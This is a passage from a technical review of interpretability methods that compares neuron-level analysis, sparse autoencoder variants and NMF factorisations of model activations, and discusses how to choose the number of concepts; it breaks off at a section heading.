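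Shone and Dunlap studied the question through neurons' outputs. An MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push in exactly opposite directions. They found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also switched neurons off to see where facts are stored. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

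Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fires from random text. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing it. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

Single poles look readable in these results, but there may be too many of them to read. inneratom-ai allowed the same small rise in prediction loss as Tigges and colleagues, and found that the Gemma 3 models need between 21.5% (the largest model) and 37.9% (the smallest) of their neurons for each token. A semi-NMF dictionary with 100 concepts gives at most 100 coefficients per token in each layer, which is much easier to read, but it leaves out an unknown amount of the activity.

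Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Single neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shafran's benchmark doesn't include single neurons, so these studies don't show whether grouping neurons works better than picking the right one. This is the most important missing comparison for semi-NMF on MLP layers. The weekday result suggests that groups can capture something single neurons miss, since the general idea of a weekday was spread over a shared core of neurons.

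Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into the MLP neurons, because the stream needs more compression and packing concepts together everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors presents this as a current belief rather than a measurement. If this is right, a learned dictionary has least to add in the MLP neurons, where Shafran and colleagues applied one, and more to add in the residual stream, where Parekh and colleagues worked and where there are no neurons to interpret instead.

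## Sparse autoencoders as dictionary learners

Like semi-NMF, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) accepts activations of either sign, so it works on the residual stream. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. The first layer, the encoder, computes the coefficients. The second, the decoder, holds the dictionary and rebuilds the activations.

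### From an activation to its coefficients and back

In the basic version described by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an activation a goes through four steps:

1. Subtract a constant vector b, which has one entry per neuron.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix E, which has one row per concept, and add a constant for each concept (the vector c).
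3. Set negative values to zero with a ReLU. This gives the coefficients u.
4. Multiply by the dictionary V and add b back.

In formulas:

u = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Vu + b

Gradient descent adjusts E, V, b and c together to lower the average of this loss:

‖a − â‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, favours small coefficients, and λ sets its weight. The method has changed little since. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same steps, with a stricter rule for which coefficients are kept in step 3.

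A simple encoder for the dictionary in the semi-NMF example, v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, −1, 2), uses the concepts themselves, divided by their squared length of 5, with b and c set to zero. For sample 1, (2, 1, 0), it gives 1 and −0.2. The ReLU changes −0.2 to 0, and the reconstruction is exact. For sample 4, (4, 1, 2), it gives 1.8 and 0.6 instead of the correct 2 and 1, because the concepts have a negative dot product and each lowers the other's coefficient. The reconstruction is (3.6, 1.2, 1.2).

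Training could fix this by changing the encoder's rows to (0.42, 0.17, 0.08) and (0.08, −0.17, 0.42), which give the right coefficients for all four samples, up to rounding. This works because the example has fewer concepts than neurons. With more concepts than neurons, no encoder of this form can recover every combination exactly, so an SAE depends on few concepts being active at once.

### Closer to semi-NMF than to NMF

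The ReLU keeps the coefficients non-negative, but V can have negative entries. As in semi-NMF, concepts can therefore partly cancel each other, and pure samples and private neurons don't guarantee a unique solution.

A semi-NMF solver computes the coefficients separately for each sample, whereas an SAE learns one encoder for all samples. The encoder needs little compute to process a new input, but it can give worse coefficients than the solver for the same dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) note in *Archetypal SAE* that a single step of an NMF solver is much like a linear map followed by a ReLU. In that sense, the encoder replaces many solver steps with one learned step.

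SAEs usually have more concepts than the layer has neurons, and one dictionary covers all the data rather than a single class or word. Training processes the activations in batches, so the full table A never has to fit in memory. For one vision model, Fel and colleagues trained for 50 passes through ImageNet, each with more than 250 million image positions.

### The L1 penalty makes coefficients too small

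Suppose a sample contains one concept, whose vector has length 1, at strength t, and the autoencoder gives it a non-negative coefficient u. The loss is (t − u)² + λu, which is lowest at u = t − λ/2, or at u = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 2 becomes 1.8, and a strength of 0.1 becomes 0. Researchers want the zero, but the penalty also lowers every coefficient that stays positive, an effect called shrinkage.

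To measure shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept a trained dictionary and the choice of active concepts fixed, then searched for the coefficients that best reconstructed the activations. For ReLU SAEs, these coefficients were larger on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. Correcting the coefficients closed only part of the gap to a better type of SAE, so the choice of concepts also contributed to the gap.

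As in NMF, an L1 penalty can be reduced without making the coefficients any sparser, by lengthening the concepts and shrinking their coefficients to match. One remedy is to fix every concept's length at 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each coefficient by its concept's length inside the penalty. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that both remedies have the same best solutions, apart from scale.

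### Choosing which coefficients to keep

Later variants mostly change the rule in step 3. The table applies several rules to two tokens and four concepts:

| Rule | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Values before step 3 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 |
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 |
| ReLU with c lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, two per token | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0, 0 |
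| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.2, 0.9, 0 |

Lowering c removes the weak values, which are often just overlap from other concepts, but it also lowers the strong ones.

**TopK** keeps only the K largest values for each sample, where K is a fixed number of active concepts, not the size of the dictionary. It needs no penalty, so it avoids shrinkage. Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU at the same L0 (the average number of active concepts), and that its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary. They also noted its main fault, that every token gets the same number of concepts. So in the table, TopK keeps a doubtful 0.3 for token A but drops a strong 0.9 for token B.

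**BatchTopK** fixes only the average number of concepts per token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the largest values across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more concepts than others. In one of their SAEs, the number ranged from one to more than 80. Because this makes a token's coefficients depend on the rest of the batch, they switch to a single fixed threshold after training. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both language models they tested, but they didn't check whether people find its concepts as easy to understand.

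**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each concept. Values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with a penalty on the *number* of active concepts, which doesn't shrink their coefficients. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing for a given token, so gradient descent gets no signal. The paper therefore uses the average loss over many tokens. Raising a threshold switches the concept off for tokens whose values were just above it, which lowers the penalty by λ per token but changes the reconstruction error. Tokens whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold give an estimate of both effects.

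On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, but its users can't set L0 directly and have to try several values of λ. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU. However, JumpReLU's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less, except at the lowest L0.

### Dead concepts

Some concepts stop activating during training. A coefficient of zero passes no gradient back to the encoder, so a concept whose coefficient is zero on every sample cannot recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a concept as dead if it was inactive over 10 million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of the concepts were dead in their dictionary of one million, 35% in the one of four million, and 65% in the one of 34 million.

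Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead concepts when they took no countermeasures, and reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million. They start the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary, as in the example above, and add an auxiliary loss. It uses the error e = a − â that the active concepts leave behind. The dead concepts with the largest values before step 3, usually 512 of them, produce their own reconstruction ê of that error, and training also minimises

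α‖e − ê‖²,

where α is typically 1/32. The dead concepts get a gradient again, and it points towards whatever the rest of the dictionary misses. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which applies SAE-like networks to several layers at once, still uses a version of this loss.

In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data with known concepts, BatchTopK SAEs still had dead concepts when only 15 could be active per sample. These concepts activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. *SynthSAEBench* takes this as a sign that training had settled in a poor solution.

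### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often replaces a general concept with narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, it may have separate concepts for full stops, question marks and commas instead of one for punctuation marks. In feature absorption, the general concept remains but is not active on some of the words it should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 concepts, a concept for female words was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 concepts, it was no longer active on "Lily" because "Lily" had its own concept.

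The sparsity penalty explains much of this. Suppose the network represents a labrador as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles. Two separate concepts need coefficients of 1 and 1, which total 2. A single concept along the sum needs a coefficient of only √2 ≈ 1.41 and reconstructs the sample equally well. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary whose labrador concept includes the "dog" direction and whose general dog concept stays off for labradors.

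Dorrell proves a stricter result for the best solutions of the L1 problem. Take two concepts at an angle θ. Over the samples where the first is off, compute

r = u₂ / (average of u₂ over all samples) − 1.

In an optimal dictionary, −cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of r. If the second concept is sometimes off and sometimes at least twice its average in samples where the first concept is off, r covers the whole range from −1 to 1 and any angle is possible. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so r is always −1 and cos θ must be 1, which would make the two concepts identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a complete dog concept and a labrador concept, so splitting is not evidence that the *network* lacks a general concept of dogs.

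Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. On text like its training data, all 14 million pairs tested met the condition. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so users could also run the check to detect when a dictionary doesn't suit their data. The theory doesn't account for the limits of a one-step encoder, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

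Dorrell also shows that a property that varies in both directions around a typical value needs two concepts pointing opposite ways, because a non-negative coefficient can't change sign. In a model with a single direction and a very small penalty, the best SAE uses one concept if the property is active in less than half the samples and an opposite pair if it is active in more. When the SAE uses a pair, a count of its concepts includes the property twice.

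**Matryoshka SAEs**, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss to protect general concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained one with 65,536 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 concepts had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary, and the loss added up the errors. If a general concept among the first 2,048 fails to activate on "Lily", a concept that comes later can't correct the error in the first reconstruction, so the loss is higher.

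They tested this with concepts for a word's first letter, at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Concepts needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The drop of two percentage points in variance explained seems acceptable for anyone who wants to interpret the concepts. However, first letters are unusually tidy categories, and nothing in the training loss prevents absorption between two concepts in the same group. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nested training doesn't fully fix these faults.

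### Where training can get stuck

Dorrell describes the best possible dictionary, but training may never reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified SAE without constants, on data where concepts rarely occur together, and shows that the reconstruction error can be zero even if none of the learned concepts match the true ones. In practice, too, low error is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true concepts. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

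Training can also stop at a solution with too much error. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the true concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has room for both. Suppose its first concept activates for each of them and its second is dead. The lowest total squared error is then 1, reached by always returning (0.5, 0.5). Changing only the dictionary doesn't help, and neither does a small change to only the encoder. The correct solution has no error, but reaching it requires reviving the dead concept.

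Tang and colleagues prove that such traps exist for many ways of merging concepts. Restarting dead concepts is one way to escape them. When they did this after 5,000 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower than with ordinary training.

Their proof doesn't show how often training ends in these wrong solutions. On artificial data with 1,000 known concepts, an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of them, so it mostly avoided the wrong solutions. Fixing some concepts in advance to known directions, which Tang and colleagues call feature anchoring, raised recovery of the remaining concepts to 87.6%. On image embeddings from CLIP, 30 anchors raised the average best match from 0.52 to 0.85. That test favours the method, because class averages served both as the anchors and as the "true" concepts.

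Tang and colleagues also explain absorption, but as a poor solution that training can get stuck in. Dorrell argues that the optimum itself cannot contain a complete general concept alongside a narrower one. A better optimiser could therefore prevent absorption on Tang and colleagues' account, but on Dorrell's it would only bring training closer to an optimum that has absorption. The Matryoshka results fit Dorrell's account better, since changing the loss removed most of the absorption.

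### Each type of SAE suits a different geometry

The rule in step 3 also determines the shape of the region in which a concept can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this shape for ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a concept is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to just one of the network's concepts only if a flat boundary separates that one from all the others. With TopK, whether a concept is active also depends on the values of the other concepts, and the regions are pyramid-like shapes that separate concepts by angle. But TopK gives every sample the same number of active concepts, which works badly if some of the network's concepts vary in many more ways than others.

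They tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU identified an outlying cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) but never scored above 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In the second test, five clusters varied along 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when more concepts were active than the cluster had dimensions.

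Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without either limit, called SpaDE. It measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of stored points and gives the nearest points coefficients that add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test and had the best scores on ten classes of photographs.

However, these tests treat position, including distance from the origin, as part of what defines a concept. Like k-means, a method based on distance may therefore separate weak and strong instances of a concept, even though they share a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes the same distinction between concepts as directions, whose sums fill a cone, and concepts as points, whose averages fill a bounded shape. Hindupur and colleagues tested only mutually exclusive concepts and don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. Two types of SAE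 may disagree about a layer because each suits a different kind of concept.

### Archetypal SAEs

When Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained the same TopK SAE several times on the same activations, changing only the random seed, they got different dictionaries. Their stability score, the average cosine similarity between matched concepts, was about 0.5 for the vision model DINOv2 (higher is better). They took this to mean that roughly half the concepts reappeared from one run to the next, but it could also mean that most concepts had only a partial match.

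Their remedy is to keep each concept close to the data. They first use k-means to summarise the activations as 32,000 centres, c₁, c₂ and so on, which then stay fixed. Each concept is a weighted average of these centres plus a small correction:

vⱼ = wⱼ₁c₁ + wⱼ₂c₂ + … + dⱼ

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the correction dⱼ can't be longer than a chosen limit δ. Training fits the weights and corrections instead of V itself. The encoder and the rule for choosing coefficients can come from any other SAE, and the team used TopK. With δ = 0 the method is called A-SAE, and with a positive δ it is called RA-SAE, for "relaxed archetypal". RA-SAE allows the correction because the centres are averages and miss the most extreme activations.

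In their published experiments, Fel and colleagues standardise the activations before learning the dictionary. This makes some activations negative, so the dictionary can have negative entries even with δ = 0. If the activations instead came straight from a ReLU layer, their weighted averages would be non-negative, and with δ = 0 the dictionary would have no negative entries, as in NMF.

The results below are for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts and 90% sparsity, which presumably means about 200 concepts are active at each position. Convex-NMF is a variant of semi-NMF that also builds its concepts from weighted averages of samples.

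| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance of concepts from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

RA-SAE reconstructs the activations almost as well as TopK and is about as stable as semi-NMF. Semi-NMF's low variance explained is probably due more to the fitting than to the method. Apart from the constant b, any SAE solution is also a valid semi-NMF solution, so a good enough semi-NMF solver should do at least as well as TopK. Fel and colleagues fitted semi-NMF by gradient descent with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks its coefficients.

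The stability figures should also be read with caution, because RA-SAE's concepts resemble one another more than TopK's do. The stable ranks in the paper (5.9 for RA-SAE and 141.6 for TopK) imply that one shared direction accounts for about 17% of the RA-SAE dictionary's squared length, against 0.7% for TopK. Even badly matched concepts from two RA-SAE runs would therefore look more alike than those from two TopK runs. In the published pseudocode, each RA-SAE concept also starts exactly at one of the k-means centres. If all runs used the same centres, they started from the same dictionary, and some of their agreement comes from that. A fairer comparison would give the TopK runs a shared start too, or repeat the k-means step for every RA-SAE run.

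Two other tests don't depend on stability. In one, Fel and colleagues looked for the concept closest to each class direction in a model's final layer. With about 32,000 concepts on ResNet50, the average similarity was 0.62 for RA-SAE and 0.31 for TopK. In the other, they made collages of four objects and checked whether single concepts could be used to identify which objects were present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94.8% for A-SAE, 81.4% for TopK and 83.0% for semi-NMF. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on how many objects the set contained, so TopK and semi-NMF were not far above that baseline.

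The restriction can prevent an archetypal SAE from recovering concepts that never occur alone. In the NMF example where the table contained only (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2), no weighted average of the samples points along either true concept, (2, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 2). Unless δ is large, the SAE would return mixtures of the two concepts in every run, and its stability score would still be high.

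## Choosing the number of concepts in a factorisation

NMF and semi-NMF require the number of concepts, k, to be set in advance. If k is too low, the factorisation merges concepts that the model represents separately. If k is too high, it splits or repeats concepts, which leaves more of them for someone to read.

The original small example, with v₁ = (2, 1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1, 2), shows both problems. At k = 1, the best concept is PCA's first direction, (1, 0.82, 0.64). Samples 1 and 2 have no concept in common, but the factorisation approximates them as 1.36 and 1.01 times this direction, and the relative error for the whole table is 0.30. At k = 2, NMF returns v₁ and v₂ and the error is zero. At k = 3, the error is still zero, but many dictionaries fit. One consists of the three individual neurons, which explains nothing, and another contains v₁, v₂ and their sum, (2, 2, 2).

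Changing k can also change every concept, so anyone who changes it has to label the concepts again. PCA keeps its first direction when it adds a second, but NMF's only concept at k = 1, (1, 0.82, 0.64), is not in its dictionary at k = 2. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026), which applies NMF to library visits, also warns that changing k can change the concepts.

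### The bend in the error curve

The simplest method is to fit the table at several values of k, plot the error and choose the point where the curve stops falling steeply. In the example, the error falls from 0.30 to 0 and stays there, so the best choice is clearly k = 2. The choice is easy here because the example has no noise and only two concepts, both fairly strong.

Real layers probably have many concepts of very different strengths. Suppose a layer has 100 concepts at right angles to one another. The second accounts for half as much of A's squared size as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on. If a factorisation with k concepts always finds the k strongest, the relative errors are:

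| k | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0 |

This curve has no sharp bend. One common rule is to draw a straight line between the ends of the curve and pick the point furthest below it. This gives k = 7 if the plot runs from 1 to 20, and k = 14 if it runs from 1 to 50. The result therefore depends on the range of the plot, and neither value is close to 100.

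Noise is a further problem because extra concepts can always fit some of it. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, point out that PCA's version of this plot slopes downwards even when every direction is equally strong. PCA's curve is also a poor guide to k for NMF, because the number of large singular values is not closely related to the number of non-negative concepts (*Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, 2022).

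### Predicting held-out entries

A better test is whether the concepts predict activations that the solver hasn't seen. Holding out samples is not enough. To reconstruct a new sample, the solver fits its coefficients to the very activations it is supposed to predict, and a dictionary of individual neurons would reconstruct any sample perfectly. Owen and Perry therefore hold out samples and neurons together:

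1. Set aside some samples and some neurons, and fit U and V to what remains.
2. Find coefficients for the held-out samples, using only the remaining neurons.
3. Find each concept's entries for the held-out neurons, using only the remaining samples.
4. Multiply the two results to predict the held-out samples' activations at the held-out neurons.
5. Repeat with other samples and neurons, add up the squared errors, and choose the k with the smallest total.

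In the small example, suppose sample 4 and neuron 3 are held out, where the true activation is 2. With one concept, the prediction is 2.64. With two concepts, the solver may find (2, 1) and (0, 1) for the remaining neurons, which gives a prediction of exactly 2. However, (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit the remaining activations just as well. With that dictionary, the first concept would need an entry of −1 for neuron 3, but the non-negativity constraint raises it to 0. The prediction becomes 3, which is further from the true value than the one-concept prediction.

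Owen and Perry warn that the correct k can give a non-zero error in this way when the factorisation isn't unique. They also describe a version that drops the non-negativity constraint in steps 2 and 3. This version predicts 2 with either dictionary.

In their simulations, holding out half the rows and half the columns worked well. Their analysis suggests that smaller held-out blocks tend to favour too many concepts and larger ones too few. A concept present in only a few samples may disappear from the remaining data, so the method can underestimate k when there are many small, tight groups.

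It makes sense to keep all the crops from one photograph on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a pattern found in only one photograph could seem to generalise because overlapping crops of that photograph are on both sides. The library study similarly leaves out whole years at a time.

### Agreement between repeated runs

If k is too high, some concepts fit noise and are likely to differ from run to run. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, used agreement between runs to choose k for gene data. The procedure, called consensus clustering, is:

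1. Run NMF many times at the same k from random starts.
2. In each run, assign every sample to the concept with its largest coefficient.
3. For each pair of samples, record the share of runs that put them in the same group.
4. Check how close these shares are to 0 or 1, which would mean that the runs agree.

The usual summary is the cophenetic correlation, which measures how well a tree of nested groups reproduces the shares. According to *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization*, Brunet's rule is to choose the smallest k at which this correlation starts to fall, and 30 to 50 runs are enough.

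The method assumes that each sample belongs to one group, which suits activations poorly. Sample 3 in the example contains v₁ and v₂ equally, so tiny numerical differences decide its group and can make k = 2 look unstable even though it is correct. *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* makes a similar objection. Two overlapping concepts can produce four kinds of sample, so the method tests how well k groups classify the samples, not whether k is the right number of concepts.

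Matching the concepts from different runs and comparing their directions avoids this problem, but low agreement still doesn't prove that k is too high. With only samples 3 and 4 in the table, k = 2 is correct, yet the runs can disagree because many dictionaries fit. High agreement doesn't prove that k is good either, since runs with k = 1 find almost the same concept every time.

One way to choose the number of concepts, k, is to compare factorisations of the real data with those of a shuffled copy. For a study of tumours, *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models* tried k from 2 to 11 on both, with 50 random starts for each. It chose the k where the cophenetic correlation of the real data was furthest above that of the shuffled copy, which gave 9 for the human genes and 5 for the mouse genes. For activations, one could shuffle each neuron's column separately, which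 keeps each neuron's values but breaks the links between neurons that concepts are supposed to capture.

### Description length

Another approach treats the factorisation as a way to compress A. To store the table, one needs U, V and the leftover errors. A higher k makes the errors cheaper to store but adds n + p numbers per concept, and the best k gives the smallest total. If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, a rough formula for the total in bits is

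(np/2)·log₂(squared error) + (k(n + p)/2)·log₂(np).

With 2,000 crops and 2,048 neurons, another concept is worth adding only if it lowers the squared error by about 1.5%.

In the made-up layer with 100 concepts, every concept passes this test, so description length would choose 100, whereas the bend suggested 7 or 14. The test can also reject a concept that matters. Suppose a concept appears in ten of the 2,000 crops and accounts for half their squared length. If the crops are of similar size, the concept accounts for 0.25% of the table's squared length. The NMF results for ResNet50 left about 32% of the squared length unexplained, so adding this concept would lower the error by only 0.8%. It would fail the test even if it caused a misclassification, as the ski pants did for the astronaut.

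The assumption of independent Gaussian noise is also doubtful for activations. Neurons that respond to the same missing concept have correlated errors, and a ReLU produces many exact zeros, which Gaussian noise would not.

### Keeping the model's predictions

None of these criteria depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations. Suppose g outputs class A if neuron 1 is higher than neuron 3, and class B otherwise. It puts sample 2, (0, 1, 2), in class B. With one concept, the sample's reconstruction is (1.01, 0.82, 0.64), which g puts in class A, although the squared error for the whole table is only 9%.

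This criterion selects the smallest k for which g's output on the reconstructed activations is acceptably close to its original output. The same k can be enough for one class but not for another. In tests by Bhusal and colleagues with 25 concepts, CRAFT's reconstructions kept the correct label for only 40% of the images in the class "train". They kept the labels for "English springer", but the probabilities still changed considerably.

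Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee predictions closer to the original ones either. On ImageNet, ICE had a lower error than CRAFT (0.296 against 0.451) but changed the predicted probabilities more (a divergence of 0.359 against 0.240). The comparison is loose because the two methods normally build their tables differently.

Checking only the predicted label can lead to a k that is too low. If every image in the table belongs to one class, a single concept close to their average may be enough for g to predict that class for every image, even though the concept does not distinguish the parts of the class. Comparing the class scores is a stricter test, because they also vary between images of the same class.

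### What a reader can take in

Someone who looks at ten crops per concept has to examine 250 crops per class at k = 25 and 500 at k = 50. This limits how many concepts an explanation should show, but not necessarily how many the factorisation should have.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the number of concepts in the dictionary separate from the number shown in the explanation. They tested explanations of text classifiers by having a language model read them and predict the classifier's answers. They used one dictionary for all classes and tried k = 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts, but showed only those with importance scores above a threshold. The best k was often very high, which they attribute to this filter. A larger dictionary can make the few concepts shown more specific without making the explanation much longer.

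The number of concepts, k, was chosen for each combination of dataset and method using two sets of 40 texts. In a single test on 80 texts, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between values of k could easily be due to chance. Some NMF runs also timed out at high k.

### How researchers have chosen k

The most common choice for one class of images is 25, but little evidence supports it. In the supplement to CRAFT, Fel and colleagues say they used 25 concepts in all their experiments, and they don't report trying other values. Parekh and colleagues used 20 per word, and Kondapaneni and colleagues used 10.

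Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on ResNet-34 with 5 to 50 concepts, in steps of 5. They measured insertion and removal scores, which track accuracy as concepts are added back or taken out. On ImageNet and COCO, another set of photographs, the scores rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. They kept 25, in line with earlier work.

This is the best direct evidence for 25, but part of the pattern may come from how the scores are calculated. The scores are areas under curves and run from 0 to 1, which suggests that the horizontal axis is the *fraction* of concepts inserted or removed. Suppose that, for every k, inserting three concepts restores full accuracy in equal steps. The insertion score is then about 1 − 1.5/k, or 0.70 at k = 5, 0.94 at k = 25 and 0.97 at k = 50. It rises and levels off much like the published curves, even though the number of useful concepts stays at three.

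The same applies to the sparsity score, the Gini index, which measures how unevenly importance is spread over the concepts. It kept improving as k grew, but adding useless concepts also raises it. If one concept has all the importance, the index is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.80 at k = 5 and 0.98 at k = 50. A fairer test would count, at each k, how many concepts are needed to restore, say, 90% of the accuracy. The experiment also used FACE's own objective, which includes the model's predictions, so results with ordinary NMF might level off at a different k.

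Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, tried 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 concepts in a text classifier and found 20 best on most measures. Classification accuracy hardly changed, but above 20 the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct. Even with 20 concepts, the researchers were confident of a clear meaning for only a little over half. Their model learns its concepts while it learns to classify, so the best number doesn't transfer directly to factorising the activations of a finished model.

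Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, choose the number of concepts based on the task. They start with a large dictionary from a sparse autoencoder and a classifier, the "teacher", whose outputs they want to reproduce. In each round, they shortlist concepts that are active in parts of the input that the teacher relies on but the current selection doesn't, and add the one that best accounts for the remaining difference from the teacher. They track the share of variance in the teacher's outputs that the selected concepts explain, but they also stop if accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, no useful candidate is left, progress stalls or they reach a limit on rounds. They then keep the set of concepts with the best validation accuracy.

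The resulting numbers of concepts vary widely. On three of the six image datasets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough for 90% of the final accuracy. On a skin-lesion dataset with only seven classes, reaching 90% took 135, so the number of classes is a poor guide to k. These concept sets cover all the classes together, so their sizes aren't comparable with 25 concepts per class. NMF also can't grow a dictionary this way, because its existing concepts change when k does. The idea of fitting more concepts than needed and then selecting from them still applies.

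### A procedure for choosing k

*Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025), a medical-imaging study, found no single criterion that always worked, and combined several into a weighted score. For concepts, it is better to look at the criteria separately, since the way they disagree often shows what is wrong. For one class of images, a reasonable procedure is:

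1. **Fit a range.** Try k = 5, 10, 15, 25 and 40, with at least ten random starts each. Put aside some whole photographs for testing.
2. **Check the predictions.** Reconstruct the activations of the test photographs and compare the class scores with the originals. Decide beforehand how much change is acceptable, and discard any k that exceeds it. If none passes, go above 40 or try another layer.
3. **Check for noise.** For the remaining values, compute the error on held-out entries and match the concepts between runs. Be suspicious of a k where the held-out error has started to rise or the runs agree no better than on a shuffled table.
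4. **Start with the smallest k left.** Look at the top crops for each concept, and count how many concepts mix unrelated things and how many are near-copies.
5. **Adjust k if the problem is general.** Raise it if many concepts are mixtures, and lower it if many are copies. A few copies do little harm if the explanation groups them together.
6. **Try the neighbouring values.** A concept that appears at k = 15 and 25 but not at 20 is weak evidence about the model.

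If only one or two concepts are unclear, factorising those concepts again is usually better than raising k. A higher k can change the concepts that were already clear, and the solver will use the extra concepts wherever they reduce the squared error most, which may leave the unclear concepts as they were.

CRAFT's recursion goes back a layer to split an unclear concept, but factorising the concept's top crops again at the *same* layer, with perhaps three concepts, is worth trying first. If the crops separate cleanly, the layer still represents the distinction and the first factorisation used too few concepts. If they don't, the network may have merged the different kinds of crop by that layer, so the next step is to try an earlier one. Either attempt uses far fewer crops than the first factorisation, so the new concepts need the same check across random starts.

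## Choosing the width and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

NMF has one main number to set, while a sparse autoencoder has two: the width k, which is the number of concepts in the dictionary, and L0, which is the average number of concepts active in a sample. TopK and BatchTopK fix L0 through K, but with ReLU and JumpReLU, L0 can change when the width does, which makes it hard to tell the effects of the two settings apart.

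### Reconstruction error always favours more

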